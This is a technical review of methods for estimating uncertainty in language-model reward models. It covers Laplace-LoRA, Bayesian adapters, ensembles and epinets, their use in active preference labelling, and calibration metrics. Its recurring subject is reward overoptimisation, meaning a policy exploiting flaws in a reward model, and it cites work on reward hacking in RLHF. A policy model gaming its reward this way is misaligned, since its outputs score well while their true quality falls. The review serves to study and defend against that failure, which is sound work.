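The advantage looks smaller in a second experiment. Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data to tune λ and to fit temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by a single constant. On the larger Winogrande set, the calibration error was 0.063 with temperature scaling, 0.048 with Laplace on all adapters and 0.038 with Laplace on the output layer alone. On OpenBookQA, the errors were 0.072, 0.035 and 0.054, in the same order. Rescaling the outputs by one constant therefore corrected most of the original overconfidence.

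Temperature scaling does well on these tests, but the temperature would be useless for preventing overoptimisation because it is the same for every response. A low calibration error on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a variance can tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

Tests on new subjects are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and tested on harder questions from another benchmark. Laplace-LoRA cut the calibration error from 0.342 to 0.179 in health and from 0.352 to 0.247 in law, while the ensemble of three reached only 0.310 and 0.327. The variance helped on unfamiliar questions, but it did not grow enough in law, where confidence and accuracy still differed by about 25 points.

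### Choosing the prior precision

With so many directions left at the prior variance, λ largely sets the scale of the error bars. The usual way to choose it without validation data is to maximise the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood, as for the linear head. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = γ/‖θ̂‖², with γ = Σᵢ fᵢ/(fᵢ + λ),

where the fᵢ are the eigenvalues of F, and γ is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. The rank-10 factors hold γ to at most 10,240. With one λ for all 4.2 million weights, the chosen prior variance 1/λ is then at least 410 times the average squared weight. LoRA also starts A at random values, which add to ‖θ̂‖² although the model learned nothing from them.

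Yang and colleagues' pseudocode contains two errors, so it is better to implement the method from the formula. The pseudocode labels F + λI as the covariance, although this matrix is the inverse of the covariance, and it adds the weight penalty instead of subtracting it. Code that followed it literally would raise λ without limit and shrink every error bar to zero. Their reported results suggest that the code they ran was correct.

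The prior variance of a reward also depends on how scale is divided between the two matrices, which is arbitrary. In the example with one number in each matrix, a = ½ and b = 2 give the same rewards as a = b = 1, but the prior variance rises from 2t²/λ to 4.25t²/λ. Two adapters that compute identical rewards can therefore have different error bars where data are sparse.

Samplawski and colleagues found a failure consistent with this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the calibration error of ordinary LoRA fell from 0.363 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.057 for the largest. With Laplace-LoRA, it rose from 0.057 to 0.457 across the same models. The 8-billion-parameter model with Laplace-LoRA answered 88% of the questions correctly but had a calibration error of 0.429. At that accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the error, so most of it must be underconfidence,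 caused by variances that were far too large.

A likely explanation is that the larger models could already answer the questions correctly. When a model assigns nearly all its probability to the training answers, the weights wᵢ are close to zero, the curvature is tiny and the posterior stays close to a wide prior. The original experiments wouldn't have revealed this problem because they used Llama-2-7B, which answered only about two-thirds of the same questions correctly. Samplawski and colleagues copied the original implementation's settings, and tuning λ for each model might have prevented the failure. A reward model that ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly by wide margins risks the same failure.

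### Later ways to make LoRA Bayesian

Most newer methods learn the spread of the weights during training instead of computing curvature. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A, and a single value for every entry of B. Training draws a random A at each step and maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, as for a variational last layer. ScalaBL places a vector s of random numbers between the two matrices, so that the adapter becomes B·diag(s)·A. At rank 8 on Llama-2-7B's queries and values, the whole model has only 512 random numbers, so near the mean its reward functions can vary in at most 512 independent ways.

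Like Laplace-LoRA, training-free Bayesianisation starts from a trained adapter. It adds Gaussian noise to A and searches for the largest noise level that keeps the loss on the training data within 0.3% of its original value. It uses the same noise level for every layer, so it does not identify which directions the data determined. The size of its error bars also depends on the 0.3% tolerance, which the user has to choose.

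Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods with the same training pipeline. The table shows calibration errors for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande (640) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.079 | 0.056 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.126 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.198 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.189 |
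| BLoB | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.108 |
| ScalaBL | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
| Training-free | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.199 |

BLoB and ScalaBL did well throughout, but so did temperature scaling. With 10,234 Winogrande questions, the differences between methods shrank, and Laplace-LoRA's error of 0.023 equalled ScalaBL's and was lower than BLoB's 0.035. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters help most when the base model knows little about the task and training data are scarce. They also tested active learning, starting with ten labelled examples and adding ten at a time. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA improved the likelihood of the test data. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA did not because so few examples gave a poor estimate of the curvature.

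BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method have no closed-form variance, so each prediction averages ten forward passes. For a reward model, ten passes take about five times as much arithmetic as one forward and one backward pass, but they avoid storing gradients. The system should use the same ten weight samples for every candidate response to a prompt. Drawing fresh samples for each candidate would lose the covariance between rewards and overstate the uncertainty in reward differences.

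*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses a mathematical link between LoRA and sparse Gaussian processes, which use inducing points, to bring the adapters closer to a Gaussian process. It learns the uncertainty in a low-rank space during training. The paper reports that training takes about 1.2 times as long as with LoRA and adds 0.42 million parameters. It tests models of up to 30 billion parameters on common-sense reasoning, text generation and mathematics, but not on reward modelling.

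There is little evidence from reward models. Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with 70 million parameters and found that penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Some newer Bayesian reward models place the distribution over quantities other than LoRA weights. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final layer's weights and a hidden representation of the response as random.

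Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the network a second output that sets the width of a Beta distribution over the preference probability. The model reads N example comparisons before it judges a pair. Their theorem shows that the loss for a single training pair is lowest at a width that depends on N and two fixed settings, but not on the pair's content. The loss therefore doesn't train the model to be less certain about unfamiliar responses.

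### Other adapters and distant text

A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of one trained adapter. Another random seed may produce an adapter that fits the training comparisons equally well but scores unfamiliar text differently, and the Gaussian gives such alternatives almost no probability. One remedy is to train several adapters and fit a Gaussian around each. Yang and colleagues do this for reward models, but they compute the variance of the average reward as though the members' errors were independent. If five members each have a variance of 1, their formula gives 0.2. But the members were trained on the same comparisons, so they share the uncertainty those comparisons leave, and adding members shouldn't remove it. Treating the five Gaussians as a mixture gives a variance of 1 plus the variance of the members' means, which measures their disagreement.

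Linearisation can also understate variance, the opposite of the inflated variances on ARC-Challenge. The gradient J(y) measures how the reward responds to tiny changes in the adapters, and it can be close to zero even when a larger but still plausible change would reverse the score. For example, suppose the reward is 5·tanh(θt), where θ is trained to 1 and has a posterior standard deviation of 0.7. At t = 5, the gradient is about 0.005 and the linearised standard deviation is 0.003. Yet θ has an 8% chance of being negative, which would turn a high reward into a low one, so the true standard deviation is about 2.4.

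Attention layers can saturate in a similar way. The query adapters affect the reward only through the softmax that distributes attention over tokens, and their gradients almost vanish when nearly all the attention falls on one token. An unusual response that produces this pattern could get a high reward while those adapters add little to its error bar. The gradient kernel does not guarantee that variance rises with distance from the training data.

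A developer can check for this problem by moving the adapter weights one standard deviation each way along a few of the posterior's high-variance directions and running the full network on both ordinary and over-optimised responses. If the reward changes much more than J(y)(θ − θ̂) predicts, the linearised variance is too small for those responses.

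## Sampling reward functions with ensembles and epistemic networks

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained with different random choices, so it can cover reward functions that differ more from one another than those a Laplace approximation covers. Each member is a complete reward function, so the developer doesn't need to linearise the network or compute its curvature. An epistemic network is designed to provide similar variety with a single model.

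### What a few members can represent

Suppose an ensemble has K members, r₁ to r_K, and r̄(y) is their average score for response y. The covariance between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt is then

k(y, y′) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σⱼ [rⱼ(y) − r̄(y)] · [rⱼ(y′) − r̄(y′)].

If the members were independent draws from the posterior, these estimates would converge to the posterior covariances as K grew.

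Most ensembles are small, though, so their estimates of spread are noisy. For Gaussian rewards, a standard deviation estimated from K members has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 35% with five members, 24% with ten and 7% with a hundred. Best-of-n makes this worse, because a search that favours candidates with a small spread will find some whose spread is small by chance. A small ensemble can also miss rare alternatives. If 10% of the plausible reward functions would give a response a terrible score, there is a 59% chance that five independent members include none of them.

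### Sources of disagreement

In practice the members aren't independent draws, and how much they disagree depends on how the developer trains them. In the earlier linear-head example, the responses in all 100 comparisons differ only in the first feature, and the curvature matrix is diag(21, 1). If a developer trains ten linear heads on that data with the same weight penalty, every random seed leads to the same weights because the objective has a single minimum. The heads then agree exactly about both features, even though the responses never differed in the second.

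Bootstrapping gives each member a different random sample of the comparisons. The members then disagree about the first feature, but no sample contains a difference in the second, so they all give that feature a weight of zero. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) criticizes bootstrapping in general for having no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data.

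Anchoring provides one by starting member j from random weights θ̃ⱼ drawn from the prior and changing the penalty from (λ/2)‖θ‖² to (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃ⱼ‖². In directions that the data don't cover, the weights stay at their starting values, so they vary across members as much as draws from the prior do. The table shows the standard deviation of the reward across a large ensemble, per unit of each feature, calculated to first order.

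| Training method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.21 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0.05 | 1 |
| Bootstrapping and anchoring | 0.22 | 1 |
| Laplace posterior, for comparison | 0.22 | 1 |

Anchoring and bootstrapping together recover the posterior. If a developer uses only one, anchoring is the better choice against overoptimisation, because bootstrapping misses the uncertainty about directions that the data never covered. Anchoring alone still understates the uncertainty where data are plentiful.

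Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's remedy is to add a fixed random prior function to each ensemble member. Member j's score becomes fⱼ(y) + pⱼ(y), where pⱼ is a small network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts fⱼ until the sum fits the labels, which cancels the effect of pⱼ on the training comparisons but not necessarily elsewhere. For linear functions this is the same as anchoring, because a penalty on the weights of fⱼ is a penalty on the distance between the total weights and those of pⱼ. For deeper networks, an advantage is that long training can't erase pⱼ. A random network approaches a GP as its layers widen, so the prior functions are approximate draws from a GP prior. The developer still has to choose their scale, which largely determines the error bars far from the data.

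Fine-tuning a whole language model isn't a convex problem, so different seeds alone produce some disagreement. But the amount of disagreement depends on the learning rate, the length of training and other settings that nobody chose to represent a prior. The ensemble members can also agree and be wrong. Suppose that in every training pair the longer answer was also the more accurate one. The labels don't determine which property the annotators rewarded, so a posterior would keep both explanations. But if length is easier to compute from the pretrained features, every member may learn to reward length, and the ensemble will then give a long, wrong answer a high score with little spread.

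### What to vary, and at what cost

Ensemble members can differ in their pretraining seed, fine-tuning seed, LoRA adapter or only their head. The table gives the requirements for five members based on Llama-2-7B, with linear heads and the rank-8 adapters described earlier.

| What varies | Weights stored | Backbone passes per response | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | 33.7 billion | 5 | Architecture and training data |
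| Fine-tuning seed | 33.7 billion | 5 | Also the pretrained starting point |
| LoRA adapter | 6.7 billion + 21 million | 5 | Also the frozen weights |
| Head | 6.7 billion + 20,480 | 1 | Also the feature vector |

LoRA saves memory but hardly any computation at scoring time. Each adapter changes the activations from the first block onwards, so each ensemble member needs its own pass through the backbone. Heads can all share one pass, but each head gives the same reward to two responses with identical features, so the ensemble can't represent uncertainty about which response is better.

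Varying the pretraining seed produces the most varied ensemble members but takes by far the most computation. Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens processes about 32,000 times as many tokens as one pass over 62,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can score a policy's outputs very differently, and that the pretraining seed heavily influences the policies trained against them. Starting from several publicly available language models would avoid new pretraining, but the resulting reward models may have different reward scales that need matching before anyone computes a spread.

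### Ensembles fine-tuned from one language model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reported an early test of fine-tuning seeds, with a discouraging result. Gleave and Irving started every ensemble member from the same pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. For bootstrapping, they randomly assigned each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member. The models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

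They first used an ensemble of 417-million-parameter models to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one it estimated to be most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total. Over five seeds, neither choosing the comparison with the highest variance nor Thompson sampling did significantly better than random selection.

To find out whether the variance was at fault, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle model on all the human labels and used it to label data for new ensembles. This let them measure each ensemble's true error as the KL divergence between its preference probabilities and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance rose from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference. The averaged preference probabilities were well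 calibrated, even though the members' disagreement correlated only weakly with the error.

A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the variance estimates than it seems, because a variance predicts the typical size of an error, while each pair has only one actual error, which may be small by luck. If two-thirds of the true variances lay within a factor of 2.7 of their median and the errors were Gaussian, even a perfect posterior would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The failure to beat random selection is therefore stronger evidence against the estimates, although having only 16 candidates per step limited how much selection could help.

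Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They suggest that thousands of members might be enough. That seems unlikely if the members share a starting point, because the sampling error in the standard deviation is already down to about 11% with 42 members, and adding more would only measure the spread among similar models more precisely. The experiment didn't include members with different pretraining, which would have tested the explanation directly. Sun and colleagues later found that the spread of their five-model ensemble hardly rose on legal or Japanese text, which is consistent with the explanation.

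### Ensembles of heads and adapters

Two papers from January 2024 tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need so that they could be used with larger models. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three types of ensemble, each with three members and built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The first used separate reward models, the second trained a shared backbone together with separate linear heads, and the third gave each member its own head and LoRA adapter. Adapters alone performed poorly because the backbone had not been trained to predict rewards, so the team first fine-tuned the full backbone with several heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on another.

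All three ensembles won more comparisons against a GPT-3 baseline than a single reward model did, as judged by GPT-4. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 samples, the separate models and the LoRA ensemble did best. In reinforcement learning, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench and the linear heads scored 4.20, a gap that could easily be due to chance given the reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10. The results table lists a score of 4.16 for separate models, but Zhang and colleagues write that they couldn't run reinforcement learning with them, so it's unclear what that score measures.

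In their main results, Zhang and colleagues rank responses by the ensemble members' average score. Averaging reduces errors even if the spread between members is useless. When they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from this average, performance didn't change significantly. The study therefore supports LoRA ensembles as a way to get better scores, but it provides no evidence that the members' disagreement is informative.

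Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to increase the disagreement directly. They stacked the A matrices of five adapters into one matrix and rewarded a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two adapters whose A matrices are each a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

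However, the regulariser ignores the B matrices, and adapters with diverse weights can still produce identical rewards for every response of interest. Random rows with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular from the start. For five rank-8 adapters on a layer 4,096 wide, the ratio begins at about 99.9% of its maximum, so the regulariser can do little more than stop the adapters from becoming alike during training.

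A bigger problem is that Zhai and colleagues train the members jointly, applying the Bradley-Terry loss to their average reward. In an ensemble of two, reward gaps of 11 and −9 give the same loss as two gaps of 1. The labels constrain only the average, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Applying the loss to each member separately avoids this. Their printed forward pass also averages the adapters inside every layer, which would leave only one score per response, so an implementation has to run each adapter separately to get a spread.

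The effect on accuracy varied. With a Llama-2-7B backbone on Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy rose from 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model to 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a small OPT model on summaries, the accuracies were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. The reported calibration errors, from 0.48 to 0.52, are hard to interpret. A model that always reported 50% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2, so the errors were probably calculated in an unusual way.

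Zhai and colleagues also measured the spread while a policy trained against the reward model. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, then barely distinguished good outputs from over-optimised ones, while the diverse ensemble's rose gradually throughout. In the summarisation test, which used a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four seeds, optimising the diverse ensemble's average reward still led to clear overoptimisation. Subtracting the spread from the reward removed the decline in gold score. This suggests even a spread without a clear Bayesian meaning can be useful. But the spread is calculated from the rewards of single responses, so it includes the arbitrary reward level of each prompt.

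### How an epistemic network works

An ensemble of M networks has M times as many parameters as one network and provides only M samples from the approximate posterior, as *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) points out. Epistemic networks address both limits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) defines an epistemic network as a network with an additional input, the epistemic index, which is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Any ensemble fits this definition, with a random whole number from 1 to M as the index that selects a member.

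The epinet is a more compact version. It adds a small network to an ordinary one, called the base network. Write z for the backbone's feature vector, as before, and e for the index, a vector of D independent standard normal numbers. Applied to a reward model, the epinet gives

r(y, e) = μ(y) + [h(z, e) + c·p(z, e)]ᵀ e.

To score a response y, the backbone first computes z and the ordinary reward μ(y), and the system draws an index e. Two small networks, h and p, then each take z and e as input and output a vector of D numbers. The correction to the reward is the dot product of e with a weighted sum of the two vectors. Each new index requires another pass through the small networks but not through the backbone.

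The network h is trainable, while p is a fixed random prior function with scale c. Before training, p makes the rewards vary with the index. Each training step samples several indices (ten in Osband and colleagues' experiments) and averages the loss over them. For preference data, both responses in a pair must be scored with the same index, so that their reward difference comes from a single reward function. During training, h learns to cancel the variation that conflicts with the labels, but variation the labels don't constrain can remain. The epinet's gradient stops at z, so the loss changes the backbone only through the base network's output.

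If h and p took only z as input, the reward would be linear in the Gaussian vector e, and the epinet would be a GP with mean μ(y) and covariance g(y)ᵀg(y′), where g = h + c·p. Such a GP has only D independent directions of variation. Giving h and p the index e as well allows non-Gaussian distributions, but the variance then has no closed form. Either way, training doesn't follow Bayes' rule. When every index is trained on the same labels, the epinet has the same weakness as anchoring without bootstrapping, and may understate uncertainty where noisy data are plentiful.

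### Why joint predictions matter

Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer response y to another response, and two independent annotators will each label the pair. If the responses are equally good, there is a 25% chance that both annotators choose y. If instead half of the plausible reward functions give y a 99% chance and the other half 1%, the probability that both choose it is 49%. The prediction for each annotator is 50% in both cases, so only the joint prediction reveals the epistemic uncertainty.

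A shared index makes such joint predictions possible. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) explains that the index introduces dependencies between predictions, which a product of separate probabilities can't represent. For a reward model, those dependencies include the covariances between the rewards of candidate responses. As with sampled LoRA weights, a system should therefore score all the candidates with one index before drawing the next.

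Joint predictions also test the uncertainty better than single predictions do. In the synthetic classification tasks of *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), all the methods made similar single predictions after tuning, but the epinet did much better than an ensemble of 100 networks on joint predictions. Its model was less than twice the size of one ensemble member. Those tasks are far simpler than scoring text, so the result shows only that the design can work.

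Osband and colleagues then tried the epinet on language tasks, adding small networks with 50 hidden units to BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters. At each step, the system examined 40 training examples and trained on the four whose predictions varied most with the index. It matched an ordinary model trained on all the labels while using half as many, on average over a set of language-understanding tasks. The same network did much worse with randomly chosen examples, so it needed fewer labels because of how the examples were selected, not because of the extra layers.

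Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, in contrast to Gleave and Irving's negative result. The tasks may explain the difference. Gleave and Irving's reward models agreed with only 59% to 66% of the human labels, so their data were probably much noisier than standard classification data.

### Choosing comparisons with ten heads

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong result for reward models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They froze the backbone of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and added ten heads, each a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. They anchored each head to its own initial weights. They simulated human annotators with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and sampled its labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average.

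For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the system chose two for labelling. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways to choose:

| Method | Uncertainty estimate | How it chooses the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None | Two random responses |
| Boltzmann | None | Random, but favouring high predicted rewards |
| Infomax | Ten heads | The pair whose preference probability varies most between heads |
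| Double Thompson sampling | Ten heads | The favourite of one random head and the favourite of another |

The final policy generated 100 responses to a new prompt and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Its score was how often the annotator model preferred that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 labels to match the score that passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor.

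The Boltzmann method serves as a control in this study. Like Thompson sampling, it concentrates the labels on promising responses, but it has no uncertainty estimate. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned its temperature and found no better method that used a single reward function. Double Thompson sampling still beat it by a wide margin, so part of the tenfold saving is due to the uncertainty estimate. Cercola and colleagues' experiment with a Bayesian head had no such control.

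They also checked the uncertainty separately after 40,000 labels. Single predictions from the ten heads were about as good as those from one head, but joint predictions were much better. To test joint predictions, they repeatedly drew two comparisons, sampled from those two with replacement to build a longer list, and calculated the joint likelihood of the list's labels. The repetition reveals dependencies without a very long list. Performance levelled off at around ten heads.

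A frozen backbone with several small heads has since become a common design. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses it to choose which responses to compare when building preference datasets. The average of the heads' outputs is the reward, and their standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty.

### A hundred heads and a tenfold saving

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) applied the idea to a full reinforcement learning system. The policy and the backbone of the reward model started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the choices. The ordinary reward came from a head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Another 100 trainable heads of the same size were each paired with a fixed random prior network with layers of 256 units. The index selects the ordinary head when it is 0 and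 one of the pairs when it is a whole number from 1 to 100.

Asghari and colleagues put the increase in parameters at well under 5%. If the feature vector has 3,584 entries, as in Gemma 2, the layer widths imply about 570 million extra weights, or closer to 6%, which is still a small increase for a hundred reward functions.

For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses. The system calculated the preference probability of every pair under each of the 100 functions and requested a label for the pair whose probability had the largest variance across the functions. After each batch of 64 labels, it updated the backbone and the ordinary head together, then the 100 trainable heads with the backbone held fixed, and then the policy.

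This system used fewer than 20,000 choices to match an offline baseline trained on 200,000, a claimed gain in data efficiency of more than tenfold. The epistemic network doesn't account for the whole gain. The offline baseline collected all its choices from the original policy, trained a reward model once and then optimised the policy against it. The new system gathered choices from the latest policy and continually updated both the reward model and the policy. It also added a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every reinforcement signal. Without this nudge, performance collapsed after a certain amount of training.

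An intermediate system, which Asghari and colleagues call online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), had the continual updates and the nudge but no epistemic network. It requested labels for two of the 16 responses, chosen at random. The difference between this system and the full one is the best measure of the epistemic network's contribution. The win-rate curves show a further improvement from adding the network, but they don't report how many labels it saved.

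Even that difference may overstate the value of the uncertainty, because the intermediate system chose its pairs at random. In one of their examples, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the lowest-variance pair was two ways of saying "positive". A simple rule that avoided near-duplicates would also have rejected the second pair. A version of the Boltzmann method, or a rule based on how much the texts differ, would have been a stronger control.

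Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with 1 million choices matching 1 billion offline. The projection comes from fitting the win rate after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

using separate values of a and b for each method. It extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the data that anyone collected. Growth from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold gain at 1 million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for the baseline. If the true ratio were 1.9, the gain would be about 340-fold. The tenfold figure is a measurement, but the thousandfold one depends heavily on the fitted curves.

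### Finding informative comparisons and resisting overoptimisation

These exploration studies show that disagreement between heads can identify useful comparisons, but using it to limit overoptimisation is harder. When a system is choosing which pairs to label, an error bar that is too wide wastes one label, and one that is too narrow leaves a pair unlabelled for a while. When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, no new label corrects the mistake. If the reward model overrates even one type of response and gives it a narrow error bar, optimisation will make that type more common.

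A penalty also needs error bars of the right size, while choosing comparisons requires only a ranking, which Das and colleagues' unweighted matrix can provide. The penalty has to work on text that the policy has learned to produce because it scores well, not on the ordinary samples from the current policy that exploration compares.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also applied modest optimisation pressure, since choosing the best of 100 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats. They kept the number of samples fixed, so they could not see whether true quality fell as selection became stronger. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues did test ensembles against overoptimisation, as did Zhai and colleagues on a smaller range of models.

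Asghari and colleagues optimised a policy further, but they kept collecting labels on its newest outputs. This keeps the training data close to the responses the reward model has to score, which should reduce overoptimisation with or without an uncertainty estimate. The one collapse they describe ended when they added the nudge. The policy's training signal came from the ordinary head and was not reduced when the other hundred heads disagreed.

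## Checking whether the uncertainty is calibrated

Anyone who plans to subtract the uncertainty from the reward should first check that the error bars are the right size. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) and a paper by Pan and colleagues (June 2026) each compare several uncertainty methods on reward models, but neither reports how the error bars behave on the responses a policy produces under optimisation.

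### Calibrated predictions

A reward model's predictions are calibrated if, among all the comparisons where it gives a response a 70% chance of winning, annotators prefer that response 70% of the time. A single comparison usually has only one label, so the standard measure groups comparisons with similar predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n)·|fₘ − pₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the n comparisons, pₘ is its average predicted probability and fₘ is how often annotators agreed. If 300 of 1,000 comparisons fall in a bin with an average prediction of 80%, and annotators agreed in 210 of them, that bin adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the error.

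Preference datasets list the winning response first, so f would be 100% in every bin and even a perfect model would look underconfident. *RewardUQ* therefore includes each comparison twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

A reward model can have a low ECE even if its predictions are uninformative. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that always predicting the base rate gives an ECE of zero. In mirrored preference data the base rate is 50%, so a reward model that gives every response the same score has an ECE of zero. They instead use scores that also reward informative predictions, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0). Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting 90% and being right 90% of the time gives a better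 score of 0.09.

ECE here measures the reward model's predictions, not the uncertainty attached to them. *RewardUQ* computes the predicted probability from the two mean rewards alone, so doubling or deleting every error bar leaves the ECE unchanged.

### Calibrated bounds

To test the error bars, *RewardUQ* uses its lower and upper bounds on each preference probability, which come from the ends of the two reward intervals. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) groups comparisons by their lower bound and counts only the bins where the bound is too high:

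EBCE = Σₘ (nₘ/n)·max(lₘ − fₘ, 0),

where lₘ is the average lower bound in bin m. A bin with an average lower bound of 60% adds to the error if annotators agreed 55% of the time, and adds nothing if they agreed 65% or 95% of the time. The upper bounds give the same total, because swapping the two responses turns a lower bound into an upper one.

This measure does not penalize intervals for being too wide. If the intervals are so wide that the bounds on every preference probability are 0% and 100%, the EBCE is zero, although these bounds contain no information.

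The EBCE also penalizes intervals that are far too narrow too lightly. Without error bars, the lower bound equals the prediction, and the EBCE counts only the bins where the prediction is too high. The mirrored data contain equal amounts of overprediction and underprediction, so the EBCE is exactly half the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.018 would have an EBCE of 0.009 with no uncertainty estimate.

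Averaging within a bin can hide errors too. Suppose a bin contains 200 comparisons with a lower bound of 60%, and the true preference probability is 90% for half of them and 40% for the rest. The average is 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the EBCE even though the bound is wrong for 100 comparisons.

### The ranking score

A second measure is needed that gets worse when intervals are uselessly wide. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Its ranking score is

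CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT),

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that are also confident. The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and the published comparison uses 0.2.

In an example with 1,000 pairs, a model ranks 700 correctly with confidence, 100 correctly without confidence, 40 wrongly with confidence and 160 wrongly without confidence. Its score is 700/(800 + 40) − 40/(200 + 160) = 700/840 − 40/360 ≈ 0.72. The table compares this model with four others that have uninformative error bars.

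| Model | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80% | 700 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Infinitely wide intervals | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No error bars | 80% | 800 | 200 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Confident in a random half | 80% | 400 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 |
| No error bars | 95% | 950 | 50 | 0.78 | 0 |

The score penalises infinitely wide intervals, but a model with 95% accuracy and no error bars still scores higher than the example, so a high score at α = 0.2 can come from accuracy alone. At α = 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. This is zero for all four uninformative models. *RewardUQ* avoids this setting because the α = 0 score can't distinguish an accurate model from an inaccurate one. For someone choosing an uncertainty method,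 reporting both accuracy and the α = 0 score would be more useful than combining them.

### Four methods on ten backbones

*RewardUQ* compares a Bayesian linear head, two kinds of ensemble and a dropout method. The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself on the comparisons. The reward for a response is a multiple of the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Randomly switching off parts of the final feature vector produces different rewards, and the method uses their spread as its uncertainty estimate.

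| Method | Source of the spread | Largest backbone | Interval half-width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 two-layer heads on frozen features | 32 billion | 2 |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion | Not stated |
| DPO with dropout | 20 random masks | 4 billion | 2 |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace posterior on frozen features | 32 billion | 0.5 |

The backbones were six general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models. The three training sets contained about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, 77,000 from Skywork and 273,000 from the Tulu 3 project. All tests used RewardBench, with results averaged over its chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning categories.

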